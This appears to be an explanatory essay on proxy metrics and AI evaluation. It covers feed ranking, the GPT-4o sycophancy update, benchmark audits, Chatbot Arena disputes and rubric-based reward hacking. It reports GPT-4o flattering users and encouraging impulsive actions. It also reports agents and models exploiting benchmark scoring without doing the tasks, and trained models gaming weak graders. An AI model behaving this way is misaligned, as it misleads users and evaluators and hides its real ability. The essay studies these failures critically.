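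Milli and colleagues published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. Contrary to one of their predictions, the algorithm left readers more angry, sad and anxious. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, so the exact figures may not apply to everybody.

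In an unplanned analysis, the researchers took the roughly twenty posts each person had rated and kept the ten that the person said they most wanted to see. This selection was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. However, nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in Twitter's selection.

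A company that switched from engagement to stated preference would exchange one set of priorities for another. People may sincerely want fewer insults aimed at them but not mind insults aimed at others. When a reader liked two posts equally, researchers tried favouring the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side, but somebody had to decide that hostility is bad even when the reader doesn't object to it.

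The drawback may also be smaller on a real platform. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and an algorithm had chosen about half of those for their predicted engagement. Polite posts from political opponents may have been scarce. Milli and colleagues also mention a study of Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, so the problem may be specific to politics.

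Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, examined the feeds of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter. They labelled the basic human values that posts expressed and compared them with how strongly the ranking promoted each post. They describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold, and trace the feed's misalignment to tensions within engagement itself. If they are right, predicting engagement better won't fix the misalignment, just as predicting cost better wouldn't have helped the hospital.

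### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

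OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it gave more detail and was less certain about the cause. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

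Changes that look harmless separately can together make training favor flattery. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering reply 3 points higher. If ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the candid reply wins by 0.6 points. Raising their share by 10 percentage points leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.2, but two such increases put the flattering reply ahead by 0.2, and training starts to push the model toward flattery.

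Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, including mathematics, coding and general chat, and the results looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, although its published guidelines for the model discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems. A small number of users also tried the new version and seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage. If users reward agreement, the trial was likely to favour the behaviour that the new reward had encouraged.

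Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. They hadn't specifically identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the good figures rather than these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as possible reasons to stop a release. It also committed to stopping releases because of testers' impressions, even when user trials look good. It planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback, and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That last change may not be enough, because a person can stay satisfied for years with an adviser who always agrees.

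OpenAI wrote both explanations of its own mistake within days. It did not report in either one how much more sycophantic the model became or how many people took part in the trial. To find out which change was responsible, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with each change removed in turn.

### The case for cheap measures

The companies had good reasons for using these proxies. Insurers already record what every patient costs. Platforms collect billions of clicks but seldom learn what people would say about a post. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Cost also helped the programme find sick people. The 3% of patients whom the cost model ranked highest had 10.5% of all active chronic illnesses, about three and a half times as many as a random selection would have had.

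These figures support using a measure that is easy to collect, but not using it alone. The hospital software improved greatly when its target included health as well as cost. A platform could similarly survey a small sample of its users and count engagement only where it predicts what people say they value. Milli and a different group of colleagues had already developed this approach.

The people affected had little say in any of the three choices. The software's manufacturer chose cost, like the rest of its industry. Hospitals accepted it, and many patients didn't know the software existed. Twitter chose engagement, although its users could switch to a chronological feed. OpenAI chose to reward approval, and its users supplied the ratings but didn't decide how much those ratings should count.

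The harms also fell on different people. Sick Black patients lost places to healthier white patients. On Twitter, readers saw political posts they didn't want, and the targets of hostile posts may have suffered as well. A GPT-4o reply could harm the same person who approved of it, so approval is an especially poor warning of harm.

The gaps took very different lengths of time to find, partly because only one was visible to individual users. ChatGPT's users could recognise flattery in a single conversation, and OpenAI knew within two days of the full release that something was wrong. No patient could have discovered the bias in the hospital software from one score. Researchers found it only by comparing thousands of patients by race, using records of illness that the software's usual accuracy tests left out.

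### What random assignment would add

Obermeyer and colleagues showed who would get a place in the programme under each target, but they couldn't show who would benefit from one. The programme is based on the assumption that the sickest patients gain the most. Some may be too ill for extra appointments to make much difference, while the same appointments might prevent a crisis in a healthier patient. Testing this would require randomly assigning similar patients to the programme or to ordinary care and comparing their health later.

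The Twitter study collected both sets of posts for the same person at the same time, which gives it a strong comparison for showing what the algorithm selected that day. Over longer periods, however, the algorithm also influences whom people follow and what authors write, so the chronological posts don't show what Twitter would be like without it. A reaction recorded straight after reading a post also can't establish a lasting change in attitude. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months.

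*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports another experiment, which reduced how much participants saw from sources that shared their politics. The time they spent on Facebook hardly changed. Their total engagement with like-minded sources fell, but they were more likely to engage with each like-minded post they still saw. A company that measured total engagement and one that measured engagement per post could draw opposite conclusions about how much people wanted such posts. These experiments change the feeds of only some users, so they can't show how people who write posts would respond if a platform changed its ranking for everyone.

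User trials of the kind OpenAI ran normally assign people at random to the old or the new version. This is a good way to learn whether an update raises approval, and the trial may well have answered that question correctly. But to detect the problem, OpenAI also needed a measure of candour that didn't depend on whether the user liked the reply.

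## Audits of benchmarks

The mathematics and coding tests OpenAI ran on the GPT-4o update may have been accurate, but they didn't show that the model was ready for release. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. A score can be valid for one conclusion and not for another, so auditors first have to ask what a benchmark's users want to infer from it.

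### From a score to an ability

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* takes its account of validity from psychological testing, where a person's answers to a set of puzzles serve as evidence of intelligence. Let $M$ be the measured scores, $I$ the conclusion and $A$ the assumptions that connect them:

$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I.$$

Bolder conclusions need more assumptions, and one false assumption can be enough to break the link.

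ImageNet is a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and computer scientists treated the drop as a measure of progress in image classification generally.

The most modest inference from a benchmark result is that models will do about as well on new photographs of the same kind. It holds if the models are independent of the test photographs, the photographs are a random sample, and there are enough of them. Researchers had spent years adapting their models to the same test set, so the first condition was doubtful. Another team therefore built a new test set by the original method and found that models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, although their ranking stayed the same. The gap was smaller for newer, more accurate models, which wouldn't be expected if models had become too closely fitted to the old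 photographs. The team therefore attributed the gap to slight differences between the two sets of photographs.

Inferring how models will do on other image benchmarks requires a further assumption. Models often score much lower on those benchmarks, but their ranking stays much the same.

Drawing a conclusion about image classification itself also requires assuming that the scoring rule reflects success at the task. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, although about a fifth of them could reasonably have several. To compensate, models are allowed five guesses, and an answer counts as correct if any guess matches the label. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model gets full marks for guessing that breed along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan, but none for guessing two similar breeds and the street sign behind the dog. The evidence therefore supports the claim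 that models with better ImageNet scores are generally better at classifying images, but not that the best ones misclassify 3.57% of all images.

Interpreting low scores also requires assumptions. In a 2017 contest, entrants used a survey of more than 4,200 families to build 160 models predicting how 15-year-olds were doing. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. We can conclude from these scores that such outcomes are unpredictable only if the models were varied enough, the sample was large enough and the survey recorded the relevant facts.

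People who use a score to make a decision must also assume that their decision rule reflects what they want, treats groups fairly and has no harmful wider effects. The hospital software predicted costs accurately, but costs were a poor guide to who needed care.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often the designers of language-model benchmarks provide the evidence needed for such inferences. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then removed papers that were clearly irrelevant. A team of 29 experts checked the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, an expert answered 21 questions about what the benchmark measured, its tasks, its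 scoring and its claims.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the concept they set out to measure. But nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the papers gave a widely accepted one. "Harmlessness", for example, is contested because people disagree about what counts as harm. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If a model solves 80% of 500 randomly chosen tasks, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points; with 50 tasks, it is about 11. A one-point lead on a leaderboard may therefore be due to chance, though testing two models on the same tasks usually makes the comparison more precise.

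Many benchmarks reuse material designed for a different purpose. For instance, the AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on them doesn't show how well it would handle larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues also assess GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but less clearly valid for measuring "logical reasoning", as some people interpret the scores. Models do noticeably worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the originals or similar material had appeared in their training data.

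The review has limits. When a second expert independently reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. It records only what papers report, so a benchmark whose paper gives no definition or statistical test could still be good.

### Do benchmarks of the same thing agree?

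Another way to check validity is to compare benchmarks with one another. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, nobody can measure a model's mathematical reasoning directly, the way one can measure a person's height. But if several benchmarks measure it, their results should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with the results of benchmarks that measure something else (discriminant validity).

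In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as reasoning or bias, and compared how each benchmark ranked the models.

Safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Some of the benchmarks may be poor measures, or they may measure different parts of a broad concept. Either way, two companies could each cite a bias benchmark on which their own model does better.

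Model rankings on one reasoning benchmark often agreed as closely with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. A high score on a reasoning benchmark is therefore weak evidence of anything specific to reasoning. The two abilities could still be distinct, since larger and newer models may be better at both.

BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups, is the clearest case of a benchmark with a doubtful label. It is supposed to measure bias, but models' rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on the reasoning benchmarks more than their rankings on the other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model. A company could therefore appear to have reduced bias when its model had mainly become better at answering difficult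 questions.

### When a test rejects a correct answer

Even a well-chosen task is of little use if the evaluator marks the answers wrongly. SWE-bench gives a model a description of a problem in real software and asks it to change the code. The benchmark marks the changes using tests that the project's programmers wrote to check their own solution.

Suppose a program is supposed to report an error when a user enters an impossible date, according to the description. The original programmers put this check in a new function called `check_date`, and their test calls that function by name. A model that puts an equally good check somewhere else will fail, because its code has no `check_date` for the test to call. The name isn't in the description, so even an excellent programmer could pass only by luck or by having seen the original code.

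SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, was supposed to exclude tasks with flawed tests. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were at fault, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions.

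That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution except the original one, a model that had never seen the original code could score no more than 83.6%. The real limit is higher, because some correct solutions will happen to pass these tests. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Near the limit, a model could therefore gain more from having memorized the original solution than from getting better at programming.

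The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI deliberately audited problems that models had failed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that 5% to 10% of all the tasks were invalid. It noted that the share would be closer to 5% under a looser standard, or if reviewers relied more on conventions that an expert on the project would know. So even counting the errors requires some judgement about what a competent programmer should be able to work out.

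Tests can also be too lenient. Epoch AI points out that a change may pass every test and still introduce a bug. Errors from overly strict and overly lenient tests may partly cancel out in the average score, but not necessarily in each model's score, because the two kinds of error can affect different models.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark intended as an improvement, but withdrew the recommendation after an audit in July 2026. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that about 30% of the 731 public tasks had faults serious enough to misrepresent a model's performance. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes these tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped the benchmark because some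 models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

OpenAI has an interest in how people judge both benchmarks because its models compete on them. But anyone with access to a task can check whether its test rejects a working program.

Mathematics problems can be scored wrongly too. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. The hardest group went from 50 problems to 43. If an answer key gives 144 when the right answer is 145, a model that solves the problem loses the point, and one that makes the author's mistake gains it. People who disagree about what mathematics is worth testing would still agree that the key needs correcting.

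An incomplete answer key is harder to notice. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes SPOT, a benchmark in which models look for mistakes in 83 scientific manuscripts. Their findings are compared with a list of 91 mistakes that the manuscripts' authors had acknowledged. Experts who examined individual cases found a real error in the units of measurement that wasn't on the list. The scoring counts any finding that isn't on the list as a false alarm, so a model can lose marks for finding a real error that the authors missed.

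### Full marks for no work

A model can also earn points without doing the task. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an April 2026 audit by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. They built an agent to exploit flaws in how benchmarks score tasks and ran it on eight of the most influential benchmarks for AI agents. The agent solved no tasks but scored at or near 100% on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld.

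This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on those scores alone, because a model with no ability can get a perfect score on six of the benchmarks. It doesn't show that any published result came from such exploits. Showing that would require examining the runs behind the result. But models can sometimes exploit scoring without a purpose-built tool. According to Buntz, METR found in 2025 that some older models exploited the scoring in every run of certain research tasks where they could see how it worked.

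The Berkeley researchers blame a failure to isolate the scoring system from the agents it scores. Hao Wang, the doctoral student who led the work, also told Buntz that the field needs better ways to write specifications that are clear to agents. The team has built a program that designers could use to scan benchmarks for such weaknesses before release.

Designers can also include a competitor that should fail. AstaBench, a set of tests for research agents, has one called Faker, which doesn't run any experiments. Zhang and colleagues report that Faker received some credit for individual steps but didn't complete any whole task. In DiscoveryBench, where models have to draw conclusions from data, Llama-3 scored 11.5 out of 100 without seeing the data and 12.1 with a method that could analyse them. Nearly all of the higher score could therefore have come from clues in the question and the description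 of the data.

### When two scores are both right

A benchmark's purpose is enough to determine whether a wrong answer key or a fake solution that passes is a mistake. But two sound ways of scoring the same model can give very different results, and the choice between them depends on how the score will be used.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to succeed in unfamiliar environments, all of which humans can solve. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which doesn't favour any company, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long task.

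Someone comparing models from different companies needs the first figure, because all the models were tested under the same conditions. A customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's features may learn more from the second. It would be a mistake to compare Astra's 99.9% with another model's score on the standard harness, or to treat the 37-point difference as progress.

von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry*, include infrastructure and constraints in their specification of a benchmark, along with the data, task and metrics. Small differences in infrastructure can even change which tasks count. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, and Epoch AI itself uses 484 because the others don't run reliably on its computers. A model that solves 360 of 477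 tasks scores 75.5%, but it would score 72% if the 23 missing tasks counted as failures. Epoch AI expects its own omissions to make a negligible difference.

Benchmark designers also choose whether to give credit for part of a task. SciCode divides 65 scientific programming problems into 288 smaller ones. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.0% of the smaller problems but only 4.6% of the complete ones. On the hardest research tasks in AstaBench, an agent called Panda had an average step score of 68.2 out of 100 but completed almost no whole tasks.

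These results are less contradictory than they look. If an agent has an independent 68% chance of getting each step of a ten-step task right, it will complete the whole task only about 2% of the time. A scientist who plans to correct the agent's work might reasonably care about the success rate on each step, but one who wants to hand over the whole job needs to know how often the agent finishes it.

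A benchmark score also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. MLE-bench enters agents in 75 past machine-learning competitions and counts how often they do well enough for a medal. An agent based on OpenAI's o1-preview did so in 16.9% of single attempts and, given eight attempts, at least once in 34.1% of competitions. Had it been equally likely to succeed in every competition, the figure for eight attempts would have been about 77%. The much smaller increase suggests that the agent could win medals repeatedly in some competitions and hardly ever in others. The 34.1% figure suits someone who can check eight entries and submit the best, but it would mislead someone who has only one chance.

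Sometimes the scoring rule changes which system looks better. SurveyBench evaluates automatically written reviews of scientific literature. Reviews by DeepResearch scored 4.42 out of 5 for content, while those by LLM×MapReduce-V2 scored 4.20. The benchmark also tested whether a model could answer questions about the topic using only passages from each review. On this test, DeepResearch scored 1.97 out of 10 and LLM×MapReduce-V2 scored 3.19. A reader who wants a good overview could therefore choose DeepResearch, while one who wants answers to particular questions could choose LLM×MapReduce-V2.

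In *Curie*, the most detailed comparison of this kind, Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a system of the same name that carries out computer-science experiments. They gave it 46 research questions, ran each one five times, and checked whether the experiment was well designed, whether the code ran and gave consistent results, whether the code followed the plan, and whether the conclusion was correct. They ran two other agents on the same questions, and all three used OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model.

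| Check | Curie | OpenHands | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 97.9% | 83.6% | 82.9% |
| Working code | 78.1% | 32.4% | 6.8% |
| Faithful to the plan | 73.4% | 40.2% | 35.2% |
| Correct conclusion | 36.1% | 10.5% | 2.3% |

Curie can accurately be described either as a system that almost always designs a good experiment or as one that usually reaches the wrong conclusion. Kon and colleagues attribute most of the wrong conclusions to mistakes earlier in the experiment, but those mistakes can't explain all of them. Curie failed the first three checks in 2.1%, 21.9% and 26.6% of runs respectively, so even if no run failed more than one of them, at least 49.4% passed all three. Only 36.1% of runs ended in a correct conclusion, so in at least 13% Curie passed all three checks and still reached a wrong conclusion.

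The three systems' average results rank them in the same order on every check in the table, so the choice of check may not matter much to someone comparing them overall. It does change the ranking in tasks about similarity search, which means finding the items in a database most like a given one. Magentic-One followed its plan in 63.6% of these runs and OpenHands in 52.3%, but OpenHands reached the right conclusion in 11.7% and Magentic-One in none. A researcher who intends to analyse the results personally might therefore prefer Magentic-One, while one who only wants the answer would do better with OpenHands.

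## Studies of graders, rubrics and written rules

No program can check whether advice is wise, an essay is persuasive or a doctor's reply is kind. Developers need human or model judges for such answers, and must turn the judgements into numbers before they can rank or train a model. Some ask judges to pick the better of two answers. Others write down what a good answer contains, either in a rubric for one question or in general rules for everything a model does.

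### From choices to scores

Developers usually convert choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer $a$ a score $u(a)$ and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring $a$ to $b$ is

$$\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}.$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a probability of about 73%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Most reward models learn from human preferences in this way.

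The formula assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single scale. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied raters who want different things. They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair equally likely to be compared, the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate against the others, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count.

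Suppose 55% of raters rank answer A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but B gets the highest score. The fitted scores give B a 63% chance of beating A, but B actually wins 45% of the time.

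Both results are defensible. A wins every head-to-head vote, while B is everyone's first or second choice and 45% of raters put A last. The choice between them is therefore value-laden in Nyrup's sense, and a developer makes that choice by fitting the model, knowingly or not. The model's result also depends on C, which is nobody's favourite. Without C, or if C seldom came up in the comparisons, A would win.

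Raters can exploit this. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.90 and C's would rise to 1.00, so A would win with 1.10. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that anyone who knows how the scores work may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In the team's example, a company trains a chatbot that helps students apply to American universities. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which spares most users a minor annoyance but could deprive a few of their chance of a degree. The team proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. Asking people how strongly they feel would help, but it would also give more influence to people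 with extreme views, which the team warns could be dangerous.

Their experiment used a real dataset in which half of the comparisons record which reply was more helpful and half record which was less harmful. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply higher for 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7% and the combined model for 25.1%. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful reply.

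The combined model had no information about which question each rater had been answering. The team therefore trained another version to predict a range of scores for each reply, and ranked replies by the bottom of the range. This lowered the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. These figures describe how the reward models ranked replies, and a chatbot trained with those models might behave differently.

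### A leaderboard run by votes

Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site using records of two million of these comparisons and found that companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

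To show how this could raise a score, the team entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that picks the best of many scores benefits from noise. The margins are about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of roughly 10 points, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average.

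LMArena replies that this advantage shrinks as new votes arrive, and estimates it at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also dismisses the larger gains in Singh and colleagues' simulation because they depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. The simulation is a weak part of the paper, which reports a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

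New votes wouldn't remove an advantage that came from real differences between versions. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model that had done about equally well on their internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them, though chance may explain part of this gap too. LMArena says a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is a fair defence if Arena voters want what other users want. The software developer Simon Willison objects that the arrangement encourages companies to game the ranking, and that hiding the other scores deprives the public of useful information.

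Companies also receive the prompts that visitors send to their models, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI have each received about a fifth of all the data. In their training experiments, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. LMArena points out that a language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

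Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several members of Singh's team work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and LMArena runs the site. Singh and colleagues want every private score published and a cap on how many versions a company can test privately at once, for example three. LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if the company had tested more than ten versions at once.

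### What sways a judge

Human and model judges both tend to prefer longer answers. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares speech models, measured this preference at 12.9% in human judges and 17.3% in model judges. One of the model judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also favoured the first answer by 4.7%.

Formatting also affects which answers graders prefer. In a small study for *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people and five models compared 30 pairs of answers. Each pair had one answer in plain prose and one with markdown, the symbols that produce headings and bullet points. The people chose markdown 57% of the time. GPT-4o chose it about as often, and the other four models chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The human figure is based on only 60 verdicts and has a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance could explain much of the 17-point gap but not the 40-point gap.

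Not every judge has these preferences. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that one of four model judges, Skywork, had no preference for length. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), length had little effect on the scores for technical answers about polymers. GPT-5 wrote two to four times as much as the smaller models trained for the task, but the extra length did not earn it higher scores. A developer therefore has to check a judge for specific biases on the kind of answer it will grade, since two judges may agree with people equally often but err in different directions.

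*Judging the Judges* defines bias as a systematic preference that human readers don't share. This definition is practical, but it misses faults that people share with the model. Users liked the GPT-4o update that flattered them, so a judge that also favored flattery would not have counted as biased.

### HealthBench

A rubric replaces a general impression with a list of specific questions. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a prominent example. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped create the benchmark's 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria. The criteria cover qualities such as accuracy, completeness, communication and attention to the person's circumstances.

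Each criterion has a weight between −10 and +10, and a model grader decides whether the answer meets it. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* explains that the final score is the points earned divided by the total positive weight. Suppose somebody describes chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for plain language, and takes away 8 for suggesting that they could wait until tomorrow. An answer that only tells them, in plain language, to call an ambulance scores 14 out of 20, or 70%. One that earns all the positive points but adds that they could wait scores 12, or 60%. If the penalty were 5 points instead of 8, the second answer would score higher than the first, at 75%.

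Physicians wrote the criteria, but they don't always agree on whether an answer meets one. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) notes that 94.1% of the cases used to check the grading were judged by exactly two physicians. When the two disagree, there is no majority. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show whether physicians disagree because they apply different standards or because each of them might answer differently on another day.

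Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared three leading models' grades with those of human experts on answers in medicine and science. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for criteria met and criteria not met. The team says this is within the range that HealthBench and a similar benchmark report for agreement between human experts. A good model grader may therefore be about as reliable as a second physician. But where physicians disagree about what counts as meeting a criterion, any grader will disagree with some of them.

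Making a rubric easier to grade reliably can also change what it measures. Two physicians who reviewed 200 HealthBench cases for *Addressing benchmarking gaps* kept only criteria that an answer could clearly pass or fail. They discarded subjective criteria, such as conciseness, which left eight cases with no criteria at all. Their version is easier to grade consistently, but it no longer penalises an answer for being too long.

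### Training on a rubric

Developers can use an answer's rubric score as a reward in training. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. A weak model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers in some runs, and a much stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, graded them in others. Three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but their grades were not used in training.

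With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. Among credits the model had just started getting, the share that all three panel members rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The graders' most common mistake was to accept answers that met only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion required a drug and its dose, a grader might pass an answer that named only the drug. Graders also gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, or for being on roughly the right topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

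Better grading didn't solve the whole problem. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

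The weighting of the rubrics may be the reason. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead or bore the reader. During training, the model met more of the criteria for inclusion (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others, while its answers grew much longer and contained more false claims. The team presents the link as a correlation, and testing it would require training on rubrics with different weights.

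This is some of the best evidence in this field that optimising a metric can defeat its purpose, because the score rose while a separate judgement of quality fell. Models also made that judgement, but a bias towards long answers can't explain the fall, since the judges preferred the shorter ones. But the team ran each training configuration only once, so chance may have affected the size of the changes.

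The strong grader looks better on HealthBench. With it, the model's score rose until the end of training, reaching 0.316, while with the weak grader the score peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. But about 76% of HealthBench's weight, like the training rubrics, rewards responses for what they include, so HealthBench could share the rubrics' fault. A developer who used one rubric to check another might miss a decline in qualities that both neglect.

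Mahmoud and colleagues also found a cheaper way to decide when to stop training. They had the model write answers when given the rubric, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked, so a developer could track the gap instead of using a panel, though this can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

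In a 2025 study described by Mahmoud and colleagues, models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader, so the researchers added criteria against this. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model can't keep optimising for the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty criteria before training begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues give a grader known biases under controlled conditions and record when a model starts to exploit them.

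### When written rules conflict

A rubric covers one question, but companies also publish general rules for their models, often called a constitution or model specification. Sensible rules can still conflict with one another. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts. They started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other.

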